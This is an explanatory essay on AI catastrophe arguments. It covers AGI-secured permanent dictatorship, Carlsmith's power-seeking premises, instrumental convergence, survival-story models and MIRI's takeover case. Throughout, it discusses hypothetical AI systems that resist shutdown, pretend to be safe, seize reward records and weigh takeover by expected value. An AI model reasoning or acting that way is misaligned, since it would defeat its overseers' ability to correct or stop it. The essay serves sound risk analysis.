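Error correction can repair stored data as it decays. Suppose the regime keeps three copies of its goals in different places, and each bit in a copy has a one in a million chance of flipping before the next check. If the regime restores each bit to the value that most copies agree on, a bit ends up wrong only when it has flipped in at least two copies, which has a chance of about three in a trillion. More copies would make such errors rarer still. Preserving the goals this way removes the slow reinterpretation that changes most institutions and lets a ruler's aims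 outlive the ruler, but it also preserves any mistakes in the original goals.

The AGI could then act on those goals by running the country itself, or the regime could build all its military and police AIs to obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to the AGI. AIs that learn on the job might drift from those goals, so the regime would reload the original AGI from time to time to inspect them. Forethought compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a cruder method, in which the regime saves a snapshot of one perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

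Replacing all soldiers and officials with loyal copies of an AGI would remove more causes of collapse than any other step. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) records how more than 1,900 regimes ended between 1789 and 2016. The most common endings were coups and changes guided by the incumbents. A coup requires disloyal subordinates, and an uprising has a better chance when soldiers refuse to shoot, so a regime staffed by loyal copies would face much less risk from either.

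A regime with AGI could also govern better. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes an old dilemma for autocrats, which is that the generals good enough to win wars are also the best placed to stage a coup. Dictators therefore often prefer loyal but mediocre subordinates, and their states are badly run as a result. AI might let dictators monitor their subordinates more closely or replace them altogether.

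Ending succession might matter less than it seems. In the data from Djuve and colleagues, a leader's natural death is the rarest way for a regime to end, although a death can lead to another kind of ending, as when a successor liberalises the country. Incumbents could also still change the regime themselves, as long as the AGI obeys living rulers who can change the rules.

A perfectly loyal state can still lose a war, so the argument also requires a coalition with enough economic and military power to defeat any challenger, which would rule out collapse through foreign invasion. If the coalition ruled the whole world, its subjects would also have no freer country to compare their own with. Caplan considers that comparison an important source of weakness in past totalitarian states.

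Forethought suggests two ways for a regime to last without ruling the world. Rival states could sign a treaty that AGIs enforce on both sides, if each state could verify what the other's AIs were built to do. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that even weak regimes kept their territory, perhaps after humanity had spread to other star systems. Natural disasters and new inventions would still threaten the regime, but Forethought expects advanced AI to predict and manage most disasters, and inventions to stop causing upheaval once civilisation has discovered nearly everything it can.

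### How low the chance of overthrow must be

A simple model shows how demanding permanence is. Let h be the chance that a regime falls in any given year, and suppose that h never changes. The chance that the regime survives for t years is then

(1 − h)^t.

History gives a rough idea of h. Djuve and colleagues found that between 1% and 5% of regimes broke down in a typical year between 1880 and the First World War, and about 20% in 1848, a year of revolutions. Their figures include peaceful changes to the rules for choosing leaders, so the rate of violent overthrow was lower. Empires last longer. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reports a mean lifetime of 220 years for 41 empires, which implies an h of about 0.45% a year.

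| Yearly chance of falling (h) | Half of such regimes have fallen after | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1% | 69 years | 0.004% | Almost 0 |
| 0.45% | 154 years | 1.1% | Almost 0 |
| 1 in a million | 693,000 years | 99.9% | Almost 0 |
| 1 in a billion | 693 million years | Over 99.99% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 69 billion years | Over 99.99% | 99% |

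A regime that starts with a 1% yearly risk of ending would have to cut that risk by a factor of a billion to have a 99% chance of lasting a billion years.

Forecasts of "stable totalitarianism" need careful reading because a regime can last a thousand years and still be far from perpetual. Caplan gave a 5% chance, in a 2008 Econlib post, that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. 80,000 Hours, in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, describes this as a 5% risk of *perpetual* totalitarianism and considers the risk much lower. In the model, if h is 0.07%, half of all regimes last at least a thousand years, but only about one in a thousand lasts ten thousand.

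The assumption that h stays constant fits Chinese emperors surprisingly well. Haywood's *Exponential reign lengths revealed and explained* reports that over two millennia their reigns ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years. But *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), a study of hundreds of premodern states, found that the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries before levelling off. If that pattern continued, a regime would become weaker with age.

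Forethought thinks AGI could reverse the pattern. Rulers who are secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

But h has to fall fast enough. Suppose the regime has a 10% chance of collapsing in its first 10 years, then 10% in the next 20 if it survives, and so on, with each period twice as long as the last. The yearly risk keeps falling towards zero, but the chance of lasting a billion years is only about 6%. If the chance of collapse in each period also halves from one period to the next, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

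Experience can't guarantee that h falls this far. A thousand years without a collapse would show only that h was probably below about 0.3%, and it would take around three million years without one to show that h was below one in a million. Error correction achieves tiny failure rates, but only because the stored copies fail independently. Copies of a single AGI share all its blind spots, so one flaw could affect the whole government at once.

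Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls this one of the weakest parts of his case and describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". The paper by Finnveden and colleagues has since supplied much of the missing detail. It gives reasons to expect a very low h, but no way to measure it.

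Permanent rule can be a serious risk even if it is unlikely. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that AGI would make h practically zero and a 90% chance that h would stay at 1%. They should put the regime's chance of lasting a thousand years at about 10%, because it would almost certainly last that long if h were practically zero. Using the average h of 0.9% would wrongly give a chance of about 0.01%.

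### What might still end the regime

Rival powers are the most obvious obstacle to a world regime. Cotra observed in *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026) that the top few AI companies were within a few months of one another in capability, which makes it hard for any of them to dominate. She thinks an intelligence explosion would make the situation much more precarious. One reason, according to Forethought, is that a small lead could soon become decisive if capabilities grow faster and faster. Rivalry also does little to help people who already live under a dictatorship, because several tyrannies could last side by side if defence is easy enough.

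The ruling group might also split. If 25 people each command some of the robots, some of them could still attempt a coup, and they would no longer need to recruit military officers. The group could prevent this by handing all the robots to an AGI that enforces an agreed constitution. But each member would have to give up personal control, and some might prefer to risk a fight.

The rulers might also change their minds. Forethought accepts that a dictator could later give up power or come to hold better values, but considers this less likely than it would be in an open society, because nobody would make the dictator listen to opposing arguments. Someone who becomes a world dictator is also more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. Still, a ruler who had a one in 10,000 chance of a change of heart each year, and who lived for 46,000 years, would have about a 99%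 chance of having one. Rulers who wanted to prevent this could use future technology to fix their own beliefs, or bind the AGI to a constitution that they couldn't amend. Forethought considers regimes that rulers could change, but never do, central to the idea of lock-in.

A regime's values can outlast it. China replaced its emperors repeatedly for two thousand years and still had an emperor in 1911. Forethought thinks the persistence of values matters much more than whether a particular person or regime survives. After AGI, rulers might be able to choose the preferences of the next generation, including those of their biological children. The population would then sincerely support the regime, which would not need to spy on them.

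*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts the opposite, that autonomous AI will leave authoritarian states less secure. The secret police can't frighten a software agent into confessing, and the agent can move across borders. The paper also predicts that regimes will be unable to keep such systems aligned with their values, while automation leaves them with more and more redundant and resentful citizens. That resentment matters less if the police and army are loyal machines, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the machines would be loyal. The lock-in argument assumes they would, but methods for aligning AI are still imperfect.

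Gunitsky retells a fable by Stanisław Lem about this worry. A paranoid king has himself mechanically extended through his whole capital, until he and the kingdom are a single machine and nobody is left to betray him. Then he falls asleep, and his dreams begin to conspire against him. A dictator who had replaced every soldier and official with AI would likewise have no humans left to help him if the AI turned against him. In the model this would count as an overthrow, but the people he ruled would then be ruled by the AI.

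## Carlsmith's six premises and the four ways out

The dictator's regime depended on AI that obeyed its owner, but another argument for existential catastrophe supposes that people build very capable AI and then lose control of it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) divides this argument into six premises and gives each a probability. Together they imply about a 5% chance that by 2070 power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity. Carlsmith chose 2070 because many readers, or their children, should live to see whether the premises come true.

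### Planning systems that understand power

Carlsmith's argument is about "APS systems", which he defines as having advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. They don't have to be AGI. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans for achieving objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model also covers the effects of gaining and keeping power. Such a system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and would use that prediction in its plans.

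AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans its moves, but it isn't an APS system because it models only the Go board. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it doesn't plan. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify unless it writes the plan to promote an objective of its own. Carlsmith deliberately makes the definition easy to meet, so some APS systems might pose little threat even in large numbers.

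Misaligned behaviour does not always involve seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of them in certain storms. That could do serious harm, but engineers could correct it. The danger is much greater if the AI hacks into other computers to improve its calculations, or resists when engineers try to take the grid away from it.

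Power-seeking might also make the damage irreversible. Unlike radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but passive, an AI that seeks power would work against the people trying to repair the damage, and it might be better at strategy than they are.

### Six premises and two sets of numbers

In 2023 Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities. The table compares their final medians with Carlsmith's original figures. Each probability assumes the premises above it are true, and each running product is the chance that all the premises up to that row are true. The labels come from Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

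| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Possibility:** people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| **Incentives:** there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| **Alignment Difficulty:** it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
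| **Power Seeking:** some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| **Disempowerment:** this grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| **Catastrophe:** the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith has doubts about Incentives because collections of specialised tools might do most valuable work without any system that plans strategically. Both Possibility and Incentives seem more likely to be true now than they did in 2021, since the strongest models of late 2026 already work as agents. If both were certain and Carlsmith's other figures stayed the same, the overall probability would be 9.9%.

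Alignment Difficulty counts a system as safe if it avoids unintended power-seeking in the situations it will actually meet, and developers have some control over those situations. The system doesn't have to share its owner's values or behave well in every physically possible situation. Carlsmith thinks that training against visible power-seeking might achieve a lot, and that tests would reveal many problems before deployment. But developers may not understand the objectives that training produces, and a system might pretend to be safer than it is. Careless developers might also deploy a system they knew to be risky because their competitors were about to deploy theirs.

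The trillion dollars of damage in the Power Seeking premise is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to come first, so the premise also requires people to have responded poorly to those warnings. The Disempowerment premise requires a much bigger, permanent disaster. Its 40% probability therefore covers both the scale of the loss and its permanence, and someone could accept that the loss would be that large but doubt that it would be permanent.

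Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on the exact result. Low and high estimates for the premises give totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He notes that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it. In May 2022 he raised the total to above 10% without revising the individual premises. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a funder, and has since moved to Anthropic, where he works on the character of its Claude models.

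The superforecasters gave a 1% chance to all six premises being true, though they were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three. The two sides nearly agree about the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, which is 14% on Carlsmith's figures and 10% on the superforecasters'. They disagree mostly about what happens afterwards. Given such a disaster, Carlsmith's figures imply a 38% chance of existential catastrophe, and the superforecasters' imply 2%. In the accounting identity from Sienicki and Sienicki, they nearly agree about P(C), the chance of the initial disaster, and disagree about Q, the chance that humanity avoids a permanent loss after it.

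Part of the gap comes from differences in values. People can agree that AI systems will rule forever and still disagree about Catastrophe, because some expect humans to live well under AI rule or think AI could be a worthy successor. If the superforecasters had given Catastrophe Carlsmith's 95%, the product of their estimates would have risen from 0.2% to 0.5%.

Carlsmith did not move far towards the superforecasters' view. He found most of their written arguments unpersuasive, wasn't sure how far their skill extends to questions about the distant future, and saw little reason to defer to forecasters on a premise that is largely about ethics. But this and other evidence that many thoughtful people give lower estimates did make him somewhat more sceptical of his own view. The superforecasters' answers also depended on the question. When Good Judgment asked for the probability of existential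 catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070, they gave 6%.

### Would a misaligned AI seek power?

The argument depends heavily on instrumental convergence. In Carlsmith's version, if an APS system plans strategically in pursuit of a flawed objective, we should expect by default that it will seek power in at least some situations, because it can recognize how useful power would be.

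Bales and colleagues discuss separately whether AI systems would seek power, whether they would obtain it, and whether that could lead to catastrophe. An OpenAI experiment offers some simple evidence on the first question. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world and rewarded them only for hiding or finding. The players learned to grab blocks and ramps and lock them in place. But they had no reason to avoid taking control of objects, and nobody was trying to discourage it.

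Alexander Turner and colleagues have turned the argument for instrumental convergence into theorems about idealised decision problems. In a simple example, an AI can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, there is a 3/4 chance that it must stay on to get its favourite. If staying on leads to 99 possible outcomes instead of three, the chance is 99%.

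Thorstad argues that power-seeking theorems don't show what the argument for catastrophe needs. The toy version suggests why, because its result depends on how the model divides up the outcomes. If there are three ways to be switched off, and the AI can choose among those too, only half of the random goals favour staying on. Staying on is also much less than taking over the world. Finally, real AI systems get their goals from training rather than at random, and training could make power-seeking either less or more likely than the theorem implies.

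In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test the convergence thesis. In their reply to critics of *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that Gallow may be right that some traditional arguments for convergence fail, at least for someone who knows nothing about an AI's goals. They consider the question open, and think anyone who wants a stronger argument should assume more about the environment AI systems will be in.

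Carlsmith agrees that the thesis is empirical and could be false. Training might remove an AI's habit of considering plans that involve seizing power, while leaving it able to plan cleverly to send all the electricity to one town. But the AI would have to understand how power could help it achieve its objective and consistently disregard that option, which Carlsmith suspects is hard to arrange.

Instrumental convergence implies only that power has some value to an agent, not that this value outweighs everything else the agent cares about. Most people want some money and influence but don't try to rule the world. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, gives the example of a father who needs some power to care for his children, but for whom more power isn't always better. Svarc argues that predicting the destruction of humanity requires the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible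 goals, seizing power is the AI's best option even if doing so destroys humanity.

A simple calculation shows when that could be true. Suppose an AI can achieve a fraction s of what it wants by cooperating with people, everything it wants by taking over, and nothing if it tries to take over and fails. If the chance of success is p, the attempt has the higher expected value only when

p > s.

An AI that gets 90% of what it wants by cooperating should attempt a takeover only if it has more than a 90% chance of success. If it expects its developers to delete it, cooperation might get it only 5% of what it wants, and then a 6% chance of success would be enough. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues similarly argue that AI systems may face hostile conditions in which people constantly replace them, take the products of their labour and frustrate their goals.

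The calculation also shows why capability matters. Svarc compares AI systems to countries, whose goals often conflict without leading them to destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries deter one another because they are roughly comparable in power, and that humans might be unable to deter a superintelligence. If p is 99.9%, even a very contented system gains by taking over, unless its goals give weight to human welfare or to rules against taking power. Svarc thinks advanced systems may well have such goals, since more capable agents often have more varied goals, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee this.

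### Does multiplying premises make the risk look too small?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, and the forecaster Eli Lifland objected that multiplying a chain of probabilities biases the answer low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". Soares used only three steps, giving an 85% chance that APS systems would become possible by 2070, a 95% chance that, if so, building aligned systems would be much harder than building misaligned ones, and a 95% chance of catastrophe if both were true. These multiply to about 77%, but he thought the total risk was higher.

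When people estimate the probability of each premise, they rarely adjust enough for the earlier premises being true. Suppose there is a 50% chance that controlling AI is hard in general. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step considered alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, control is probably hard, so the chance of the second rises to 82%, and if that happens too, the chance of the third rises to 89%. The chance of all three happening is therefore 36.5%, almost three times as high.

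The number of premises can also affect the estimate when it shouldn't. If someone is reluctant to give any premise more than 80%, their final probability can't exceed about 51% with three premises or 26% with six. Splitting a premise in two then lowers the final probability, even if nothing about the world has changed.

Carlsmith tried to correct for these problems. He rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also rewrote it as an argument for safety. These rewrites are a weak test, as he admits, because he had the original figures in mind and tried to make the versions agree. He also points out that an argument with fewer premises can hide how many things must go wrong for a disaster to happen, and that some disasters do require many.

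The superforecasters' estimates are better evidence of the gap between the two methods. Their median probability for the whole argument was 1%, five times the 0.2% from multiplying their medians for the premises. A product of medians can differ from the median of the forecasters' own totals for purely statistical reasons, so the gap doesn't measure the bias exactly, but it shows that the choice of method can matter a great deal when the probabilities are small.

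The answer can also be too low because catastrophe doesn't require all six premises. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system might do great harm without meeting the definition of APS. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He excludes other routes, including the human dictatorship described in the previous section.

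### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues start from survival instead, and argue that people who expect humanity to survive should have to explain how. They describe four "survival stories", any one of which would be enough: *technical plateau* (scientific barriers), *cultural plateau* (a ban), *alignment* (harmless goals) and *oversight* (detecting and disabling dangerous systems).

The authors compare the stories to four biased coins. Humanity survives if the first lands heads, and otherwise tosses the second, and so on. It is destroyed only if all four land tails:

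P(doom) is the product of four probabilities: that there is no technical plateau; that there is no ban, given no technical plateau; that alignment fails, given neither a plateau nor a ban; and that oversight fails, given that the other three ways out have failed.

If each story has a 50% chance of coming true if the earlier ones fail, P(doom) is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 20% chance, P(doom) is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

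| View | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| 20% for each story | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 41% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Hopeful about alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Hopeful about a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |

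The strong optimist is nine times as confident in each story as the pessimist, but thinks doom is 6,561 times less likely. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's confidence unreasonable. Even someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful must be at least 90% confident that alignment or oversight would work to keep P(doom) at or below 5%.

This method doesn't fully address Soares's view that anyone arguing for survival should list the things that must *all* go right. In the four-coin model only one thing has to go right, so every extra way to survive makes doom less likely. If survival instead required four successes, each with a 50% chance, the chance of survival would be 6.25% and the chance of doom 93.75%. Giving 50% to everything is therefore not a neutral starting point, and the important question is whether one success would be enough.

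Carlsmith's forecast ends in 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity will survive AI for a few thousand years. The longer time frame makes every survival story harder to believe. For example, if current methods can't produce systems that plan well, that might delay extremely powerful AI by decades, but it is weak evidence for a barrier that would last for millennia.

A ban would have to last just as long. Governments would have to agree that the danger was real and give up large benefits, while trusting their rivals to do the same. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident might persuade them, as the *Hindenburg* disaster helped end passenger airships. They conclude that safety measures that prevent small accidents might also prevent the ban that would have stopped a fatal one. They recommend "accident leveraging", or being ready to push for a ban after an accident, and stress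 in their reply that this doesn't mean causing one. Vredenburgh worries about a regulator who leaves safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident, because the regulator would be using the victims as a means to protect others.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh doubts that governments could ban AI merely as a precaution. Each new system adds only a little risk and may bring large benefits, so no single decision looks reckless. The danger appears only when someone considers all the decisions together. Cappelen and colleagues reply that this year's development makes next year's harder to stop, and that a careful decision-maker would count this effect among the risks of this year's development. They concede that the problem is serious in practice.

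In this scheme, an AI counts as aligned if it has no reason to destroy humanity, even if it is indifferent to people and studies mathematics or leaves for space. But if a powerful system left harmlessly, developers would build another that stayed and did useful work. Systems built to serve rival companies would also inherit those companies' conflicts. Svarc replies that conflicting goals don't explain how humanity would be destroyed, and that the original paper's examples of failed alignment are mostly old or artificial. Cappelen and colleagues respond that they never claimed alignment was very unlikely, only that its probability is below the strong optimist's 90%. They also point to newer research in which leading models schemed against their overseers in tests.

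Oversight has to work almost perfectly for a very long time. If the chance of a fatal failure is 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one over 3,000 years is 95%. To have a 90% chance of surviving that long, people would have to keep the yearly risk below about one in 28,000. Every safety method also relies on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a switch. AI could help improve safety, but Cappelen and colleagues expect periods when protection temporarily falls behind dangerous abilities, and one such period could be enough for a fatal failure. The same arithmetic made a permanent dictatorship seem unlikely, but here the risk that builds up over time is to humanity.

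### What if the list is incomplete?

The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that Cappelen and colleagues will overestimate the risk if they have missed a way humanity could survive. For example, there might be many superhuman systems, and even if all of them were misaligned, the others would stop any one that tried to take over. Dung compares this to the human population, in which no individual could destroy everyone and large groups find it hard to coordinate on doing so.

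Cappelen and colleagues are willing to add this as a fifth story. They illustrate its appeal with a simple model in which each superintelligent system has a 50% chance of being aligned. If there is only one system, humanity is equally likely to get everything or lose everything. If there are many and they bargain peacefully, the aligned half might secure about half the world's resources, which is enough for humanity to survive. But the systems might fight, or the misaligned ones might be more capable because their developers spent nothing on safety.

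Arguments that list steps to disaster have the opposite weakness, since they can miss other routes. Dung therefore treats an estimate like Carlsmith's as a lower bound and one like Cappelen and colleagues' as an upper bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

This is a sensible check, but it works only if both bounds use the same definition of catastrophe. If AI systems ruled forever but left people free in their private lives, that could be a catastrophe by Carlsmith's definition, but Cappelen and colleagues classify it as survival. The lower bound could then exceed the upper bound even if all the probabilities were right. Each figure is also a bound only if the probabilities behind it are right. The superforecasters gave Carlsmith's whole argument a probability of 1%, below his "lower bound" of 5%.

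Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. Someone who has considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has probably covered most of the reasons the friend might stay away. This reasoning is weaker for AI, because people know from experience why friends miss parties but have no experience of civilisations surviving superintelligence.

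Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how much an open-ended extra category could change P(doom). Adding one unknown survival story with a 50% chance halves P(doom) from 6.25% to 3.125%. If the category contains four such stories, P(doom) falls to 0.39%. Since nobody knows how many stories are missing, Grossi doubts that any single number or range is justified.

If Vredenburgh is right, the estimate could also be too low. A technical plateau might not save humanity, because less powerful AI could gradually make economies, governments and armies so fragile that some later shock caused a collapse. She compares this to a financial crisis, in which banks become more vulnerable for years without any of them planning a disaster. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if such systems eventually caused extinction, they were powerful enough to do so, and there was no technical plateau in the relevant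 sense. This reply preserves their classification but makes a technical plateau less likely, so someone who gave it a 50% chance while thinking only about superintelligence should now give it less.

Vredenburgh would also count a future in which people survive with unacceptably low wellbeing. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their definition leaves this out but doubt that including it would add much to the total. They ask why AI systems that had pushed people down to bare subsistence in a competition for resources would stop there.

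### Are the four stories independent?

The formula for P(doom) doesn't assume independence, because each probability is conditional on the earlier failures. Choosing these probabilities is difficult. Cappelen and colleagues say that the challenges to the different stories are structurally independent, but also that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. An AI in conflict with humanity, for example, would be both misaligned and hard to oversee.

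Grossi argues that people who start from ignorance should therefore not give every story 50%. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. If alignment has failed, these methods have failed too. Grossi supposes that they make up half of the possible methods of oversight, and so reduces the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 25%:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%.

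Grossi also divides the methods into three equal groups: those that need aligned AI, those that need a successful ban and those that need neither. Only the last group can work after alignment and a ban have failed, so the chance of successful oversight falls to a third of 50%, and P(doom) rises to 10.4%. Grossi describes the rise from 6.25% to 9.4% as roughly a 33% increase, but it is 50%.

Grossi's numbers are not quite consistent. He also assumes that oversight by AI is certain to work if alignment succeeds. With a 50% chance of alignment, AI oversight alone should then succeed at least half the time, but his calculation gives it only 25%. The general point still holds that oversight is less likely to succeed if alignment fails, so anyone estimating the chance of oversight has to assume that alignment has already failed. The published reply by Cappelen and colleagues does not respond to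 Grossi or discuss independence.

Trying to make one story come true can also make another less likely. Grossi imagines that an accident leads governments to restrict AI and research loses its funding. Someone still builds a powerful system, but more slowly and mostly through AI improving itself. People would then understand the system less well than if research had continued, and their control methods would be outdated. The AI might also learn that people had tried to stop it from being built and conclude that they were a threat. A failed ban would therefore reduce the chances of both alignment and oversight, even though it might have been worth trying.

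## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies": a sudden takeover

Some researchers put the risk far above Carlsmith's 5%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if anybody builds a superintelligence using methods and knowledge like today's, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". *The Problem*, a separate web essay by MIRI, makes the same case and reports that the institute's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

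The claim has conditions attached. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict when superintelligence will arrive, and they don't think aligning one is impossible. In an earlier essay, *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky allowed that ordinary human science could manage it with a hundred years and unlimited retries. The end state they predict is literal extinction, after a takeover that is over before people can respond. Their argument has five steps:

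1. Training gives a superintelligence goals that nobody chose.
2. Those goals conflict with human ones once the system is powerful.
3. The system can win a conflict with humanity.
4. It has no reason to spare people.
5. Nobody can repeat the first real test.

The last step in the argument is that nobody would be left to learn from a superintelligence's first serious failure, as Yudkowsky and Soares think. Without this step, the argument would describe a dangerous prototype, like early aircraft, which killed many pilots but left wreckage that engineers learned from.

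For all five steps to be true with 90% probability, they must average about 98% each, given the ones before. Yudkowsky distrusts this kind of multiplication, and there may be other routes to extinction. Still, if an objection makes even one step moderately doubtful, the probability from this argument falls well below MIRI's figure.

### Goals that nobody chose

Engineers arrange a language model's billions of weights in a mathematical structure, and an algorithm adjusts them until the output scores well, so engineers don't write the model's behaviour line by line. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, repeats its comparison of engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

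Here, a system has a "goal" if it keeps working toward the same result when something gets in the way. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about winning, but if its opponent blocks one plan, it finds another way to win. MIRI argues that any system able to finish long projects in an unpredictable world has to behave like this, and that companies want such systems because they are useful.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry is unconvinced, and answers the question in the title of *What Does AI Want?* with "nothing much". The mathematician Timothy Gowers had a similar doubt when he debated Yudkowsky in January 2025. He recalls in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that his main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. This doubt loses much of its force if "wanting" only means what Stockfish does, because an AI could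 be dangerous without any inner life. It is less clear whether powerful AI will pursue one set of aims as persistently as Stockfish does, across every situation.

Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a company rewards an assistant for answers that users rate highly. A system with the goal of helping users and a system with the goal of getting high ratings might give identical answers for years. They would behave differently only once they could seize the computer that records the ratings.

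MIRI expects training to produce unpredictable stand-ins for the intended goal, and its main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants. It gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. A system might likewise learn a stand-in for human welfare that no longer matches it once the system has new options.

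Critics respond that models might generalize human values well enough from their training. Kraus points out that no engineers could pause evolution, look at the results, try clever test cases and make changes. The computer scientist Boaz Barak goes further in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, arguing that developers have more control over their models than parents have over a child they raise for 18 years. He writes that ChatGPT sometimes gives a wrong answer, but doesn't depart from its developers' plans the way a child might become an artist when the parents wanted medical school.

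MIRI replies that this control extends only to behaviour. A tiger trained not to eat its keeper has learned to associate certain actions with certain results, but it doesn't share the keeper's interest in staying alive. Similarly, an AI could pass an ethics exam because it knows what people value, without valuing those things itself.

The evidence fits both views, because they make nearly the same predictions about systems that have no chance of taking over. Barak's evidence still has some weight, because training could have failed to produce even reliable helpfulness. MIRI's tiger example shows that good behaviour can occur without good goals, but not how often it does. The claim that this happens nearly always, rather than just often, depends on the evolution analogy holding quite closely, and the differences Kraus lists are large.

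### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the standard argument for existential risk from AI is invalid. As they reconstruct it in the journal *Ratio*, the first premise is that superintelligence is possible and would be outside human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. Together, these seem to imply that a superintelligence might have a goal incompatible with human survival.

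Müller and Cannon reply that the premises use "intelligence" in two different senses. To escape human control, a system would need *general* intelligence, the ability to think about anything, as people can. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end.

Suppose a program whose goal is to win at Go can work out that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent. It can evidently think about much more than Go, so perhaps it could also conclude that some things are more important than winning, and it might then give up its goal. A program that couldn't reach that conclusion may be too limited to threaten anyone.

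One answer is that an agent can consider a thought without being motivated by it. In suicide chess, players use the usual pieces but try to lose them. Someone could learn everything about chess without finding out whether to play it or suicide chess. A superintelligence might likewise understand why people think murder is wrong, predict their arguments perfectly, and still keep playing Go. "Intelligence" can then mean broad skill at predicting and steering events in both premises.

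This answer seems to keep the argument valid. Whether systems that can reflect on anything tend to revise their goals is still an empirical question, and humanity would be safe only if they revised them in its favour. Müller and Cannon don't claim that they would. They conclude that this argument fails, which is compatible with AI being an existential risk. Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on claims about what training produces, and these could be true even if some combinations of goal and intelligence are unstable.

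### Could it win?

MIRI asks readers to picture a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI expects them to beat humanity through better technology, as a modern army would beat one from the 11th century.

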